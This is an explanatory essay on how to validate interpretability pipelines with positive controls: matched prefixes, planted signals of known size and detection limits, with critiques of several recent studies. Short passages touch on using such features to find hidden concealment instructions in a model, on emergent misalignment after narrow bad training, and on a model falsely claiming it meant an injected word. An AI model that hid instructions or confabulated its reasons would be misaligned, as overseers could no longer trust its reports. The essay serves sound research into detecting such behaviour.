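Across all changes of batch size and number format, these shifts changed only 0.076% of the classifications Khatri's probes made on the prompt. However, the probes were for sentiment and spam, which are easy to detect, and a probe for something subtler would have more examples close to its decision boundary. The shifts also had no consistent direction, so a pipeline can detect a systematic effect smaller than 1% if it averages over enough texts.

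Rounding affects probe verdicts more when it changes the generated text. In bf16, changing the batch size gave 25% of texts a different token at the twentieth position, even though the software always chose the top-ranked token. At that position, probe verdicts changed in 12.9% of cases where the tokens had diverged and in 0.15% where they matched. Two runs with the same prompt and a temperature of zero therefore may not produce identical tokens. Khatri recommends running the generated text through the model again before applying a probe, as replay does.

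Replay itself introduces a rounding difference, because it processes all the tokens at once while generation processes them one at a time. *TOPLOC* (2025), another method for checking which model a company ran, compares activations from these two procedures and accepts a match within set tolerances. In *The Illusion of Equivalence* (2026), Chodavarapu and Xu compared generation with and without a KV cache. In fp32, the two gave the same tokens on all 600 test problems for each of three models, and their probabilities were almost identical.

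Chodavarapu and Xu also report very large differences in fp16, but these are hard to attribute to rounding. In their main experiment, the two procedures produced different texts every time, and in one model the activations were almost uncorrelated at the first step after the prompt. In their smaller experiment comparing fp16 with fp32, the fp16 predictions differed only about a hundredth as much as in the main experiment. The two runs in the main experiment may already have been processing different inputs.

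The researcher should replay both conditions with the same software, batch size and number format. Using activations saved during generation for one condition and replayed activations for the other would add another difference between them.

### A design with matched prefixes

A control based on prefilled context needs two prefixes with different tokens, each followed by the same text. The pipeline has to detect which prefix came first from the shared text alone.

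1. Write two prefixes with the same number of tokens and the same formatting, such as an instruction to reason in questions and an instruction to reason in steps.
2. Generate a set of continuations, half after each prefix, and cut them to the same length.
3. Replay every continuation after both prefixes.
4. Compute features only from the positions of the continuation.
5. Train the classifier on some continuations and test it on others, keeping the two replays of any one continuation together.

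Every continuation now appears once in each condition. A classifier given only the words must label both copies the same way, so it gets one of the two right and scores exactly 50%. Any higher score has to come from the activations.

The design also has a built-in negative control. The first layer computes its keys and values from the tokens' starting vectors, before attention has brought in anything from the prefix. In a standard model, the continuation's keys and values are therefore the same after both prefixes in the first layer, apart from rounding, and differ from the second layer up. A classifier that uses only the continuation's first-layer cache should score at chance.

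Some published experiments come close to this design. G. and Lindsey paired a vague prompt, which asks the model to think of a food and explain why it is interesting, with a specific prompt of the same length, which asks it to describe haggis. They began the answer to both with "Haggis is" and let Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct continue. In all eight pairs, the entropy of the model's predictions was higher after the vague prompt, where the model might have been about to choose another food. But they generated new text for each condition, so the continuations could differ as well as the prompts. Replaying the same continuation after both prompts would remove that difference.

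The matched design guarantees a difference but not its size. The researcher can roughly vary the size by making the prefixes more alike or by putting neutral text between the prefix and the measured positions. The researcher should judge the result by the features, not by whether the model's final answer changes, because an answer already at its limit can't move (a later section describes such a case with prefilled reasoning).

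### Length and formatting as shortcuts

The control becomes far too easy if the features include the prefix. Suppose the prefix and the continuation have 100 tokens each, and the pipeline averages the keys over all 200 positions. Half of the average comes from tokens that differ by design, so the classifier can succeed even if nothing from the prefix has reached the continuation. Attention features have a similar problem because the attention weights from later tokens to the prefix depend directly on the prefix's keys. Researchers who include those weights should report them separately.

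Prefixes of different lengths cause another problem. In Llama models, each key also depends on its token's position. If one prefix is ten tokens longer, the whole continuation moves by ten positions, and its stored keys change even in the first layer. A template difference that adds formatting tokens has the same effect and also gives the model extra tokens to attend to.

Correcting for length afterwards is difficult, as one study shows. *Persona Intensity Produces a Dose-Response Shift in KV-Cache Spectral Shape* compared caches from texts that models had written under personas of different strengths, and its analysis went through four stages.

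| Stage | Change in the analysis | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Subtract a linear effect of text length | 9 of 16 comparisons significant after correction for multiple tests, with differences of up to 2.83 standard deviations |
| 2 | Allow the effect of length to differ between personas | Every comparison near chance (below 0.55 on a scale where 0.5 is chance) |
| 3 | Find and correct an inconsistency in how the experiment's arms extracted their features | An apparent finding that the effect was specific to personas turned out to be false |
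| 4 | Compare the five strengths using consistent extraction | One measure of the shape of the singular values rises with persona strength (rank correlation 0.67) |

The first stage would have looked like a clear pass. That stage relied on the assumption that each extra token affects the cache equally under every persona. Suppose instead that each token adds 1.0 to some measure under a neutral prompt and 1.2 under a strong persona. At 200 tokens, the totals are 200 and 240. Subtracting one shared slope leaves a gap between the groups, but fitting a separate slope for each group removes it.

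The second correction could also have removed a real effect of the persona. If a persona changes the cache a little with every token, the change will appear as a steeper slope. The regression doesn't show whether that slope comes from the persona in the context or from the different words the persona produces. The matched design avoids this ambiguity because the lengths and the words are the same in both conditions.

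The surviving result has a respectable size (1.41 standard deviations between the neutral baseline and the third of the five strengths), and the deposit argues that it is separate from the effect of longer answers. But it emerged only at the fourth attempt, after the earlier results had been seen, so it needs a test on new data. The deposit deserves credit for reporting the stages that failed.

### Luxia's prompt-swap test

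Luxia's post, *Transformers Have Computational Signatures Orthogonal to Semantic Content*, includes an experiment that resembles a control with prefilled context. Someone had objected that luxia's features might be detecting the system prompt stored in the cache rather than how the model was reasoning.

To test this, luxia gave the model a system prompt to reason in the Socratic style, by asking questions, and then a user instruction to write linearly. The model followed the user and wrote plain linear exposition. The classifier scored 50%, which is chance, at telling these texts from ones written in the ordinary linear mode. Luxia concluded that the features track what the model executes rather than what is in the prompt.

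Part of that conclusion is reasonable. In the third run, the classifier recognised about 65% of the Socratic texts, well above chance. If it had done so by detecting the Socratic system prompt, it should also have recognised the swapped texts, which had the same prompt. It didn't, so the prompt alone probably doesn't explain the earlier success.

But the model wrote linear prose in both conditions, so features that only follow the words would also have scored near chance. The result therefore doesn't show that the features track a process separate from the text. It also doesn't show that the Socratic prompt had stopped influencing the model's computations. The contexts contained different tokens, so their keys and values differed, and the classifier failed to detect that difference, as it had failed to detect a change of temperature from the KV features.

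Luxia's test can't rule out the possibility that the features are insensitive to any prompt that stays in the context without changing the writing. If so, they would score 50% whether or not the Socratic prompt still affected the model's processing. To rule this out, luxia would first have to show that the features pass a control with prefilled context. Luxia could replay the same linear texts after different prefixes, using both the Socratic prompt and a stronger contrast, such as a change of topic.

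| Result of the replay | What luxia's 50% would then mean |
|---|---|
| Features detect the change of topic but not the Socratic prompt | The features can register context, and the Socratic prompt left a weaker trace than the change of topic |
| Features detect neither | The features may miss anything that stays in the context, so the 50% says nothing about the prompt's influence |
| Features detect both | The prompt does leave a trace, which the original test may have missed because of noise or a small sample |

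The first result would support luxia's interpretation, but only for traces at least as strong as the change of topic. The third result would contradict it.

Sample size matters here too, and Luxia does not say how many swapped texts there were. If there were 18 of each kind, matching the 18 Socratic texts in the third run, the classifier would need 24 of 36 correct to beat chance at the 5% level. A classifier with a true accuracy of 65% would reach that score only about half the time.

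Until luxia or someone else runs such a control, the pipeline is a poor choice for finding hidden instructions. If a system prompt told a model to conceal something and the model's answers looked normal, a null result from these features would resemble the prompt-swap result. It would not be evidence that the instruction had no effect inside the model.

### Where the model uses its prompt

A pipeline could also miss a prompt because it measures the wrong layers. In *Probing the Prompt KV Cache*, Bannihatti Kumar, Arivazhagan and colleagues (2026) investigated which parts of the stored prompt a model needs while it writes an answer. They let the model process a prompt, replaced the prompt's keys and values from a chosen layer upwards, and checked whether the model could still solve the problem.

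They used two main replacements. The first came from a neutral template, which kept the chat formatting but replaced the user's words with the letter "a", repeated until the prompt had the right length. In the second, all the keys and values were zero. On 100 school mathematics problems, Qwen3-4B, an open model with 36 layers, solved 90% with its cache intact.

| Layers replaced before the model writes its answer | Neutral template | Zeros |
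|---|---|---|
| Top 6 | 88% | 48% |
| Top 9 | 87% if replaced after 25 generated tokens | 1% |

The two scores for the neutral template are close to the original 90%, and a gap of 2 points is only two of the 100 problems. In the top six layers, the model apparently needs the prompt's positions to contain something in the form of a prompt, but hardly needs the actual words. The same pattern appeared in all four models tested, which had 4 to 8 billion parameters, and on two sets of programming problems.

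Zeroing the keys and values puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, because a position with a zero key still receives some attention while its zero value contributes nothing. The collapse with zeros therefore does not show that the model needed the prompt's content in those layers. The neutral template is a fairer test because it removes the content but keeps the format.

In lower layers, the cache's content matters. When Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues inserted a cache from a different task, parts of that task appeared in the answer. In one example, they asked Qwen3-4B to sort coordinates with merge sort. After 15 tokens, they replaced the cache from layer 12 upwards with one from a prompt about sorting email addresses with bubble sort. The model kept the function name it had already written, but went on to write a bubble sort that split its data at the "@" sign.

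In a control with prefilled context, the upper-layer cache at the prefix's own positions differs between prefixes, so a probe there can identify the prefix even if the model makes little use of that information when it writes. A pass therefore shows that the probe can read the cache, but not whether the pipeline can detect context that affects the model's computation.

It is better to measure at the continuation's positions, in layers where attention has already brought in content from the prompt. The splicing results suggest that much of this happens below the top six layers in Qwen3-4B. Once the content is in the residual stream at a later position, it can pass through the remaining layers there without further attention to the prompt. The depth varies between models, so a researcher should run the control layer by layer. If the features pass in the middle layers but fail when the pipeline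 averages over all layers, the averaging is the likely cause.

### Asking a model whether it meant a word

Researchers have also asked models directly about inserted text. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) showed several of Anthropic's Claude models a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind. Lindsey prefilled the answer with a random, unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The models usually replied that it was an accident.

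A model could reach this verdict by rereading the sentence and working out that "bread" was an unlikely answer. Or it could use what it had computed before the word appeared, including its prediction of what it would say next. To distinguish these possibilities, Lindsey repeated the test but added a vector representing "bread" to the residual stream at positions before the prefilled word. Claude Opus 4.1 now often claimed it had meant the word, and sometimes invented a reason why bread had come to mind.

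Across 50 pairs of sentences and words, the effect was strongest in a layer slightly past the middle of the model. Adding the vector only after the prefilled word, while the model was processing the question about it, had no similar effect. The tokens were the same with and without the vector, so the text alone can't explain the change in the model's answer. The answer must depend partly on activations from before the word appeared.

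G. and Lindsey found related evidence in Llama-3.1-70B, using their pairs of vague and specific prompts. They asked the model to answer and then report whether someone had prefilled the start of its answer. When they began the answer to the vague prompt with "Haggis is", the model reported a prefill. They then replaced the cached keys and values of the vague prompt with those of the specific prompt, which was about haggis. In five topics where the model reliably detected the prefill, its probability of reporting one had been between 0.56 and 0.99. After the replacement, that probability fell below 0.01 in four topics and to 0.16 in the fifth.

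The reverse also worked. When the model had chosen its own topic, swapping in a cache from a prompt about something else could make it wrongly report a prefill. The researchers produced this error for all eight topics, but they tried the swap at several points in the text and counted a topic if any point worked. Swapping at the first generated token produced the error for five of the eight.

Questions about prefilled words are therefore a better positive control for self-reports than questions about temperature, because the inserted word and the model's earlier predictions are both available inside the layers. But the word has to conflict with what the model would have written. The formatting also has to match, because Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* that models can recognise inserted text partly from formatting artefacts.

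G. and Lindsey's replacement is also relevant to the prompt-swap test. It changed the model's verdict even when they made it after the model had finished its answer, just before the model began to consider whether someone had prefilled that answer. The stored prompt could still affect what the model wrote next, although the answer was already fixed. Llama-3.1-70B is much larger than luxia's model and the task is different, but the result shows why texts that look the same are not enough to conclude that a prompt has no further influence.

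## Planted signals of known size

To plant a signal, the researcher adds a pattern of a chosen size to the data and checks whether the pipeline finds it. A prefilled prefix guarantees a difference in the activations, but the size of that difference is unknown at the point where the pipeline measures it.

In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) used planted signals to study chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. They suspected that probes trained to predict the final answer from activations partway through this reasoning might be detecting whichever candidate answer the model is about to name next. Other researchers had often taken the success of such probes as a sign that the model had already decided.

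The main task was DecisionDepth, a set of synthetic puzzles with several candidate answers. The probes used activations from the token just before a wrong candidate first appeared in the reasoning, only in cases where the right one had not yet appeared. In Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, one probe identified the candidate about to appear 96.6% of the time. A second probe of the same design, trained on the same activations to identify the final answer, scored 22.1%, compared with 18.6% for guessing. That low score is informative only if the second probe could have detected the final answer had the activations encoded it.

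### From doses to a detection limit

A full test with planted signals has five steps:

1. Choose a signal and a unit for its size. Han and colleagues used the model's own vector for the correct candidate, so a dose of 1 adds the whole vector.
2. Add the signal at several doses. They used 1, 0.1 and 0.03.
3. Rerun the entire pipeline at each dose, including the training of the probe.
4. Repeat each dose with fresh random draws and record how often the pipeline detects the signal.
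5. Find the smallest dose that the pipeline detects reliably, which usually means at least 80% of the time. This is the detection limit.

The third step matters because parts of the pipeline can weaken a signal. Suppose the signal shifts one token's activation by one standard deviation, and the pipeline then averages over 100 tokens. The average shifts by a hundredth of a standard deviation. If the tokens are independent, averaging reduces the noise only tenfold, so the signal becomes ten times weaker relative to the noise.

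The limit also depends on the sample size. In the simplest case, the pipeline reduces each text to one number with a standard deviation of 1 and compares the averages of two groups of *n* texts. For a one-sided test at the 5% level, the shift it detects 80% of the time is

$$\delta = (1.64 + 0.84)\sqrt{2/n}$$

This formula gives 0.50 for 50 texts per group and 0.25 for 200. Most interpretability pipelines are too complicated for one like it, so researchers have to measure the limit by planting signals of known size.

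A natural manipulation can't provide this number. A pass shows only that the difference was large enough for that test, and a failure, like that of luxia's KV features on temperature, shows at most that it was too small. Varying the strength of the manipulation ranks the conditions but doesn't measure the size of the difference in each.

Han and colleagues reported one fit per dose, so their curve is a rough one. The table gives the final-answer probe's accuracy on DecisionDepth.

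| Planted dose | Qwen3.5-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.1% | 24.0% |
| 0.03 | 24.9% | 21.7% |
| 0.1 | 31.7% | 28.9% |
| 1 | 97.5% | 86.7% |
| Guessing | 18.6% | 19.2% |

A score counted as a detection only if it was at least three standard errors above guessing. For Qwen, with 353 puzzles, that threshold is about 24.8%. The score at the smallest dose is barely above it, and a second fit could easily have fallen short. For Llama, the threshold is about 25.9%, so the smallest detectable dose lies somewhere between 0.03 and 0.1. Llama scored lower with the smallest dose than with no planted signal, but the difference is only about one standard error.

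If these models encode the final answer along the planted direction, the signal is weak. Han and colleagues estimate that it is below about a thirtieth of the full dose in Qwen and between a thirtieth and a tenth in Llama.

The limit doesn't transfer between tasks, even with the same model and type of probe. On logical-deduction puzzles from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard, Qwen's probe recovered the full dose 87.9% of the time. At a tenth of the dose it scored 17.7%, against 17.3% for guessing. The null result on those puzzles therefore doesn't rule out a signal that the same type of probe would have detected on DecisionDepth.

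### A failed control and its redesign

Han and colleagues also tested whether a probe can find the model's eventual answer after the model has read a question but before it starts to reason. They used MMLU, a benchmark of four-option exam questions. On their first attempt, the probe did not recover the planted answer well enough to pass the check they had set.

The design of the probe helps explain the failure. It gives each option *k* a score

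$$s_k = (Ux)^\top (V a_k)$$

where *x* is the activation, *a* with subscript *k* is the model's vector for the text of option *k*, and *U* and *V* are learned matrices that reduce each vector to four numbers. The gap between the scores of options *j* and *k* depends on the difference between their vectors. In MMLU, the options tend to have similar meanings and therefore similar vectors, which makes them hard to separate. The planted signal was also one of these vectors, so planting option B altered the activation in much the same way as planting option C.

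Han and colleagues recorded this attempt as uninformative. Their plan allowed one redesign, in which they replaced the vectors for the option texts with four fixed codes, one for each position in the list. They kept the layer, prompt, data split and thresholds the same. The probe then recovered the planted answer 100% of the time at full dose and 88.2% of the time at a tenth of that dose.

They looked at the activations without a planted signal only after this. On those, the probe scored 26.6%, compared with 25% for guessing and 27.6% for always choosing the most common position. Their reported z-score of 1.26 implies a sample of roughly 1,200 questions, which would put their three-standard-error threshold at about 29%.

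This null result is much more informative than the first attempt because the control passed. The probe could easily find a position code at a tenth of the full dose, so the activations at that layer are unlikely to contain a code of similar strength.

But the redesign also changed what the probe tested. A model might represent the content of its answer, such as "mitochondria", without yet representing that this answer is option C. The first version was designed to detect content, but its control failed, so the study has no result on that question. The redesigned version can only rule out an encoding of the answer's position.

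The null result also applies only to the point before reasoning begins. In a separate experiment with Qwen3-8B, Han and colleagues used a probe that draws on all the preceding reasoning. It beat its baseline for the final answer by 40 percentage points, even at positions where the reasoning had not yet mentioned any option letter. This doesn't contradict the null result, because the model, the probe and the positions all differed, but it shows why the original label, "No Early Belief", was too strong. Han and colleagues changed it to "Final-Answer Signal Not Detected".

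Redesigning a failed control is risky because researchers who keep adjusting it will eventually find a signal their probe can detect. Han and colleagues guarded against this by limiting themselves to one planned redesign and not looking at the natural result until the control had passed. However, their record of the plan is not public, so readers cannot check the order of events.

### Dose curves in different units

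A detection limit is meaningful only in the units of its dose, and two other studies show how much those units can differ.

Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, studied very small networks that learn to add two numbers and keep the remainder after division by 97. Truong took snapshots during training, then briefly tripled weight decay, a setting that shrinks the weights, and measured the effect on test loss. The aim was to match each snapshot with one from a different training run that would respond in the same way.

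The baseline method matched snapshots by three standard measurements: the size of the weights, the training loss and the test loss. Adding 15 descriptors of the weights, activations and gradients reduced the mismatch in responses by 16.1%. To check this gain, Truong took the part of the descriptors that the standard measurements don't predict and shuffled it between runs. The gain was at least as large in 30% of these placebo tests, so the original gain isn't good evidence that the descriptors can match snapshots across runs.

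For the positive control, Truong planted a signal in that same part of each descriptor. The signal was the part of the true response that the standard measurements don't predict, and one unit of dose was one standard deviation of the descriptor's remaining variation. At a dose of 0.5, about 20% of placebo runs did at least as well as the run with the planted signal. At a dose of 1, the figure fell to 1.6% and stayed there at higher doses, so Truong took 1 as the detection threshold.

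Planting a signal also increases the total variation, so this threshold must be converted before it can be compared with the real descriptors. If the signal and the existing variation are uncorrelated and each has a standard deviation of 1, the total standard deviation is √2, and the signal makes up 1/√2, or about 0.71, of it. Truong reports a converted threshold of 0.710. On the same scale, the signal already in the descriptors measures 0.092, so reliable detection needed a signal about 7.7 times as strong. That ratio may be somewhat too high, because the control had no doses between 0.5 and 1. A dose of 0.5 converts to about 0.45, still nearly five times the descriptors' own signal.

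Truong concludes in the abstract that the control makes insensitivity an unlikely explanation for the null result. That is true only for signals at or above the threshold. The signal these descriptors are known to carry is far below it, so the test would probably have missed that signal even if it carried over perfectly from one run to another. Insensitivity is therefore a likely explanation for the failure to detect it. In the body of the paper, Truong is more careful and makes no claim about weaker signals.

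*Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) tests for benchmark contamination, which occurs when a model has seen test questions during training. The method trains a probe at each layer to separate suspect questions from similar ones the model has supposedly never seen. Because a probe can detect differences in wording even before the first layer, the method measures how the probe's accuracy changes with depth. It then subtracts a baseline, the change found between two groups of unseen questions.

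Braun planted signals in simulated activations. The test reaches 80% power at a planted effect of about 1.5, in units specific to the simulators. This corresponds to a rise in probe accuracy of roughly one to two percentage points between the embedding layer and the best later layer. At that effect size, power was 86% in a simple simulator with independent layers and 78% in one that imitates a residual stream. Each figure comes from only 40 to 60 simulated datasets and is uncertain by about ten points in either direction, so both are compatible with 80%.

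Truong's threshold of 1 and Braun's of 1.5 can't be ranked. Truong used real snapshots and reported whether the signal stood out from the placebos at each dose, but not how often it would do so in new data. Braun estimated how often the test succeeds, but only on simulated activations.

Even nearly identical numbers can be unrelated. Jia (2026), in *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension*, tested a pipeline that uses language-model features to predict recorded brain activity. Jia simulated brain responses as

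$$y = \beta x + \text{noise}$$

where *x* is a planted feature with a variance of 1. With 100 random draws at each strength, the pipeline reached 80% detection at a β of 1.49. This looks almost the same as Braun's 1.5, but β is only meaningful relative to the simulated noise. If Jia had doubled the noise, it would have taken a β twice as large to produce the same signal-to-noise ratio. For this reason, Jia does not treat 1.49 as an effect size in real brain recordings.

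Jia's study also shows why testing with a single strong signal isn't enough. In one test with a strong signal, the pipeline's predictive score was 0.987, but in the real data, the average correlation between predicted and recorded activity was below 0.01 in all three datasets. Recovering the strong signal showed that the software worked, but gave little evidence of whether it could detect effects of a realistic size.

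Simulated data can also leave out noise that affects the real test. When Braun ran the contamination test on real models, the baseline varied with how the unseen questions were split. Its standard deviation was 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the null distribution, which was computed with the baseline held fixed. If the two sources of noise are independent, their combined standard deviation is 1.6 to 1.9 times the one used in the test. Including the extra noise raised the *p*-value of the only apparent detection from 0.0075 to 0.0745.

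The simulations had not shown this problem because they split the questions by a close approximation of the variable that drove the differences between them. With real text, researchers have to choose an approximation. When Braun used a poorer one in the simulations, power fell from 82.5% to 45%. The limit of 1.5 is therefore probably too optimistic for real models.

### Controls that cover only part of the pipeline

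A planted signal tests only the steps after it is added. Han and colleagues added theirs to activations they had already recorded. If they had recorded activations at the wrong token, the probe would still have found the planted answer. On DecisionDepth, the 96.6% score for the next candidate makes such a mistake unlikely, because the same probe did little better than chance at random positions. The MMLU test before reasoning had no similar success with a natural signal to support it.

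*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives a clearer example. Emergent misalignment is the finding that training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated topics. Nadaf identified a small set of directions associated with the model's persona and tested one theory of why the bad behaviour spreads so easily. The theory was that the model can move along these directions with almost no change to its ordinary predictions, which would leave little to stop the shift during training.

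To test this, Nadaf shifted the model's weights by a distance ε along each direction and measured how much the predictions changed. Near the starting point, the change *L* follows a power law:

$$L(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\beta}, \qquad \log L \approx \log c + \beta \log \varepsilon$$

An exponent β of 2 is ordinary, and a higher β means the direction is unusually flat. A fitting program estimates β as the slope of log *L* against log ε. It returned 2.001 for the persona directions, so they were not unusually flat. Nadaf supported this interpretation with four controls.

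| Control | Runs on the model? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Planted curve with exponent 2 | No | 2.00 |
| Planted curve with exponent 4 | No | 4.00 |
| Matched random directions | Yes | 2.002 |
| Change in predictions when ε doubles | Yes | About fourfold, as expected for an exponent of 2 |

The planted curves are lists of numbers that go straight into the fitting program, bypassing the model. They show that the program would return 4 for data with an exponent of 4, so it does not return 2 for everything. But they would not have revealed, for example, that the software had shifted the wrong weights.

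The other two controls run on the model, but both have an expected exponent of 2. No control shows that the whole pipeline would detect a flat direction in this model if there were one. Nadaf acknowledges this gap but argues that the two kinds of control together are enough to treat 2.001 as a real measurement. The argument is reasonable, though it relies on combining two partial tests.

With little extra work, the researcher could test the steps together by shifting the weights by ε² instead of ε along an ordinary direction. Since *L* grows with the square of the distance, it would then grow as ε⁴, and the full pipeline should return 4. The researcher would have to choose values of ε that keep the shifts within the range where the power law holds. This test would show that the pipeline can recover a higher exponent from the model's own predictions, though it would not create a naturally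 flat direction.

For a pipeline that reads activations, the equivalent is to add the signal while the model runs, as researchers do when they test causal claims.

### Whether planted signals are too easy

The main objection to planted signals is that natural ones may have a more complicated form. This objection applies to the control of Han and colleagues, who planted the same vectors that the probe uses to score candidates. The probe therefore only has to learn to match a vector with itself. A model's own representation of its answer might lie in a different direction, vary from question to question or be spread over many directions.

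A linear probe cannot detect some signals at any dose. Suppose a researcher adds a vector to half the texts in one condition, subtracts it from the other half, and leaves the second condition unchanged. The two conditions still have the same average, and a linear probe fitted by least squares can only detect a difference between averages. A dose curve for a vector added to every text would not reveal this failure.

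This concern arose in practice when Braun tested real models. The contamination test found planted signals in simulated activations, but it found nothing conclusive in models that other researchers had deliberately trained on part of PIQA, a benchmark of everyday physical reasoning. Those researchers had included each chosen question either 7 or 50 times. The trace left by this training may have been too weak for the test, or it may have had a different form from the planted signal. The dose curve can't distinguish these explanations because Braun has no way to convert a planted dose into a number of repetitions.

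Han and colleagues have some evidence that their probe works on more than planted vectors. It read the next candidate from Qwen's natural activations almost as well as it read the planted answer at full dose. But this natural signal may be unusually easy to read, because a model that is about to write a name must represent it strongly.

They also trained larger probes, with up to 6.3 million parameters, on the DecisionDepth activations from before the reasoning starts. Accuracy rose to 95.9% on the training data but stayed between 15.7% and 19.3% on new puzzles, where guessing would score 17.6%, so the larger probes memorised more without learning to predict the answer. This makes it less likely that the small probe missed a nonlinear signal at that point, but they did not repeat the test at the later positions where the reasoning is about to name a candidate.

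Researchers have answered the objection by limiting their claims to the class of signal they planted. Truong restricts the conclusion to signals that are linearly aligned with the response. Han and colleagues say that their control establishes sensitivity to the injected code but does not rule out a natural signal in another form. Narrowing the claims is right, but it gives up much of what made the question interesting. For example, the claim weakens from "the model has not yet chosen an answer" to "this probe found no position code as strong as a tenth of the planted dose".

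Researchers can widen the claim by planting several kinds of signal and reporting a limit for each. They could spread the same total strength over many directions, vary the direction with the topic of the question, or add the vector to some texts and subtract it from others. If a pipeline misses one of these signals at every dose, its null results don't apply to signals of that form. But no set of planted signals can cover every form a natural one might take. Training a model to have a known difference avoids part of this problem, because the researcher doesn't choose how the model encodes the difference.

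## A positive control that scored below random directions

Planted signals may be easier to find than natural ones, so it helps to have a positive control that the model produces by itself. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) used known moral directions as this control when testing whether chat models draw on moral content to refuse a request. At the token where one model decides whether to refuse, these directions scored no higher than random ones, so the test could not show whether the model draws on moral content there.

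The study covers four open models: OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. Most of the detailed tests use OLMo.

### The projection test

A direction here is a vector in the residual stream, found by subtracting one average activation from another. Reblitz-Richardson computed the refusal direction by subtracting the average over requests the model answers from the average over requests it refuses. The three moral directions come from three datasets of paired moral and neutral texts. In a typical pair, the moral text describes a woman returning extra change that a cashier gave her by mistake, and the neutral text describes her counting her change before leaving the shop. The moral subspace is the set of all vectors that can be made by adding multiples of these three directions.

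The projection test measures how much of a direction *v* lies inside a subspace. If the columns of *U* are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the subspace, the score is

$$f(v) = \frac{\lVert U^\top v \rVert}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

A direction entirely inside the subspace scores 1, and one perpendicular to the subspace scores 0. A vector of length 5 whose projection onto the subspace has length 3 scores 0.6.

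Unrelated directions also overlap a little. OLMo's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, so a direction drawn uniformly at random typically scores about √(3/4096), or 0.03, on a three-dimensional subspace. That baseline is too low for vectors computed from activations. Activations vary mostly along a few directions, and two vectors computed from them tend to overlap along those directions even if they have nothing else in common.

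Reblitz-Richardson therefore drew random directions with the same covariance as the activations, meaning that they have the same variance along each dimension and the same correlations between dimensions. Their scores form the null distribution. A direction counts as related to the moral subspace only if it scores at least 0.05 above the 95th percentile of that distribution.

For the positive control, Reblitz-Richardson left out each moral direction in turn and projected it onto the span of the other two. At OLMo's content tokens (the words of the texts themselves), the three scores were 0.52, 0.56 and 0.64. The null's 95th percentile for the moral subspace was about 0.27, so the control passed easily.

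### The same control at the decision token

The moral directions gave a different result at OLMo's decision token, a formatting token just before the model's answer.

| | Content tokens | Decision token |
|---|---|---|
| Known moral directions | 0.52 to 0.64 | 0.40 to 0.47 |
| 95th percentile of random directions | 0.27 | 0.557 |

The moral directions scored somewhat lower than before, but the larger change was in the random directions, whose 95th percentile doubled.

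If the refusal direction scored 0.42 at this token, that would be typical of both moral and random directions, so it would not favour either description. A score of 0.10 would be lower than both typical scores, but it would not be evidence that moral content is missing, because moral content doesn't raise a direction's score above chance at this token. A larger sample wouldn't help, because the moral and random scores overlap however precisely the researcher measures them.

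The comparison may have been slightly unfair to the control. Each moral direction was projected onto only two dimensions, while the null apparently used all three, and random directions score higher on a larger subspace. Scaling the null down by √(2/3) gives a 95th percentile of about 0.45, which is within the range of the moral directions' scores. Even then, none of them would exceed it by the required 0.05.

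The failure would have gone unnoticed with a different null. Against the 0.03 expected from directions drawn evenly from all 4,096 dimensions, scores of 0.40 to 0.47 look like a triumph. *SteerCheck* (2026), a method for auditing experiments that steer a model by adding vectors, compares three kinds of random direction:

| Random directions | What they preserve |
|---|---|
| Drawn evenly from all dimensions | Only the length of the vector |
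| Drawn from the eight directions along which activations vary most | The main region that activations occupy |
| Built from the original paired differences, with the sign of each flipped at random | The data and the method of construction, but not the consistent difference between the two conditions |

Covariance matching is closest to the second kind. Adding the third to Reblitz-Richardson's test would be useful, because it would show how high a direction scores when it comes from the same moral and neutral texts with the labels scrambled. *SteerCheck* warns that such directions can stay partly aligned with the original one, so a researcher would also have to measure that alignment.

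Reblitz-Richardson also reports that OLMo's refusal direction scores only 0.14 on the moral subspace from content tokens, below both the random and the moral directions there. This score doesn't make up for the failed control, because the refusal direction and the moral subspace come from different token positions. A model could represent the same moral content along different directions at the two positions, and the overlap would then be low even if refusal depended on that content. A control for this comparison would project the moral directions from the decision token onto the subspace from content tokens.

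### Participation ratio

Random directions score high when activations vary along only a few dimensions, because a three-dimensional subspace then takes up a large share of the available room. The participation ratio measures how many dimensions the activations effectively use:

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

Each λ is the variance of the activations along one of the covariance matrix's principal directions. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) describes the ratio as a soft count. Four directions with a variance of 1 each give a ratio of 16/4, or 4. If one of the four has a variance of 10, the ratio falls to 169/103, or about 1.6, because that direction now accounts for most of the variance.

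| Model | Decision token | Last content token | Average over content tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 14.7 | 62.8 | 40.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.6 | 42.4 | 32.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.3 | 97.3 | 26.7 |

The values at the decision token are probably low because every prompt ends with the same formatting. The token's starting vector is the same in every prompt, so all the variation has to come from what attention brings in.

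The ratio also gives a rough estimate of how high a random direction should score. If activations varied equally in *D* dimensions and not at all in the rest, a random direction would typically score √(*k*/*D*) on a *k*-dimensional subspace of those *D* dimensions. For *k* = 3, that is 0.45 when *D* = 14.7 and 0.27 when *D* = 40.4, the content-token average. The measured 95th percentiles were 0.557 and 0.27, so the estimates are in the right range. They are not exact, because a 95th percentile should be higher than a typical score, but at content tokens the two are about equal.

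The 0.45, the 0.557 and a related null for cosines all depend on the same activations, and the formula can't confirm the figure of 14.7 effective dimensions because it takes that figure as its input. Reblitz-Richardson therefore goes too far in describing the three as independent estimates that put the decision token at about 15 effective dimensions.

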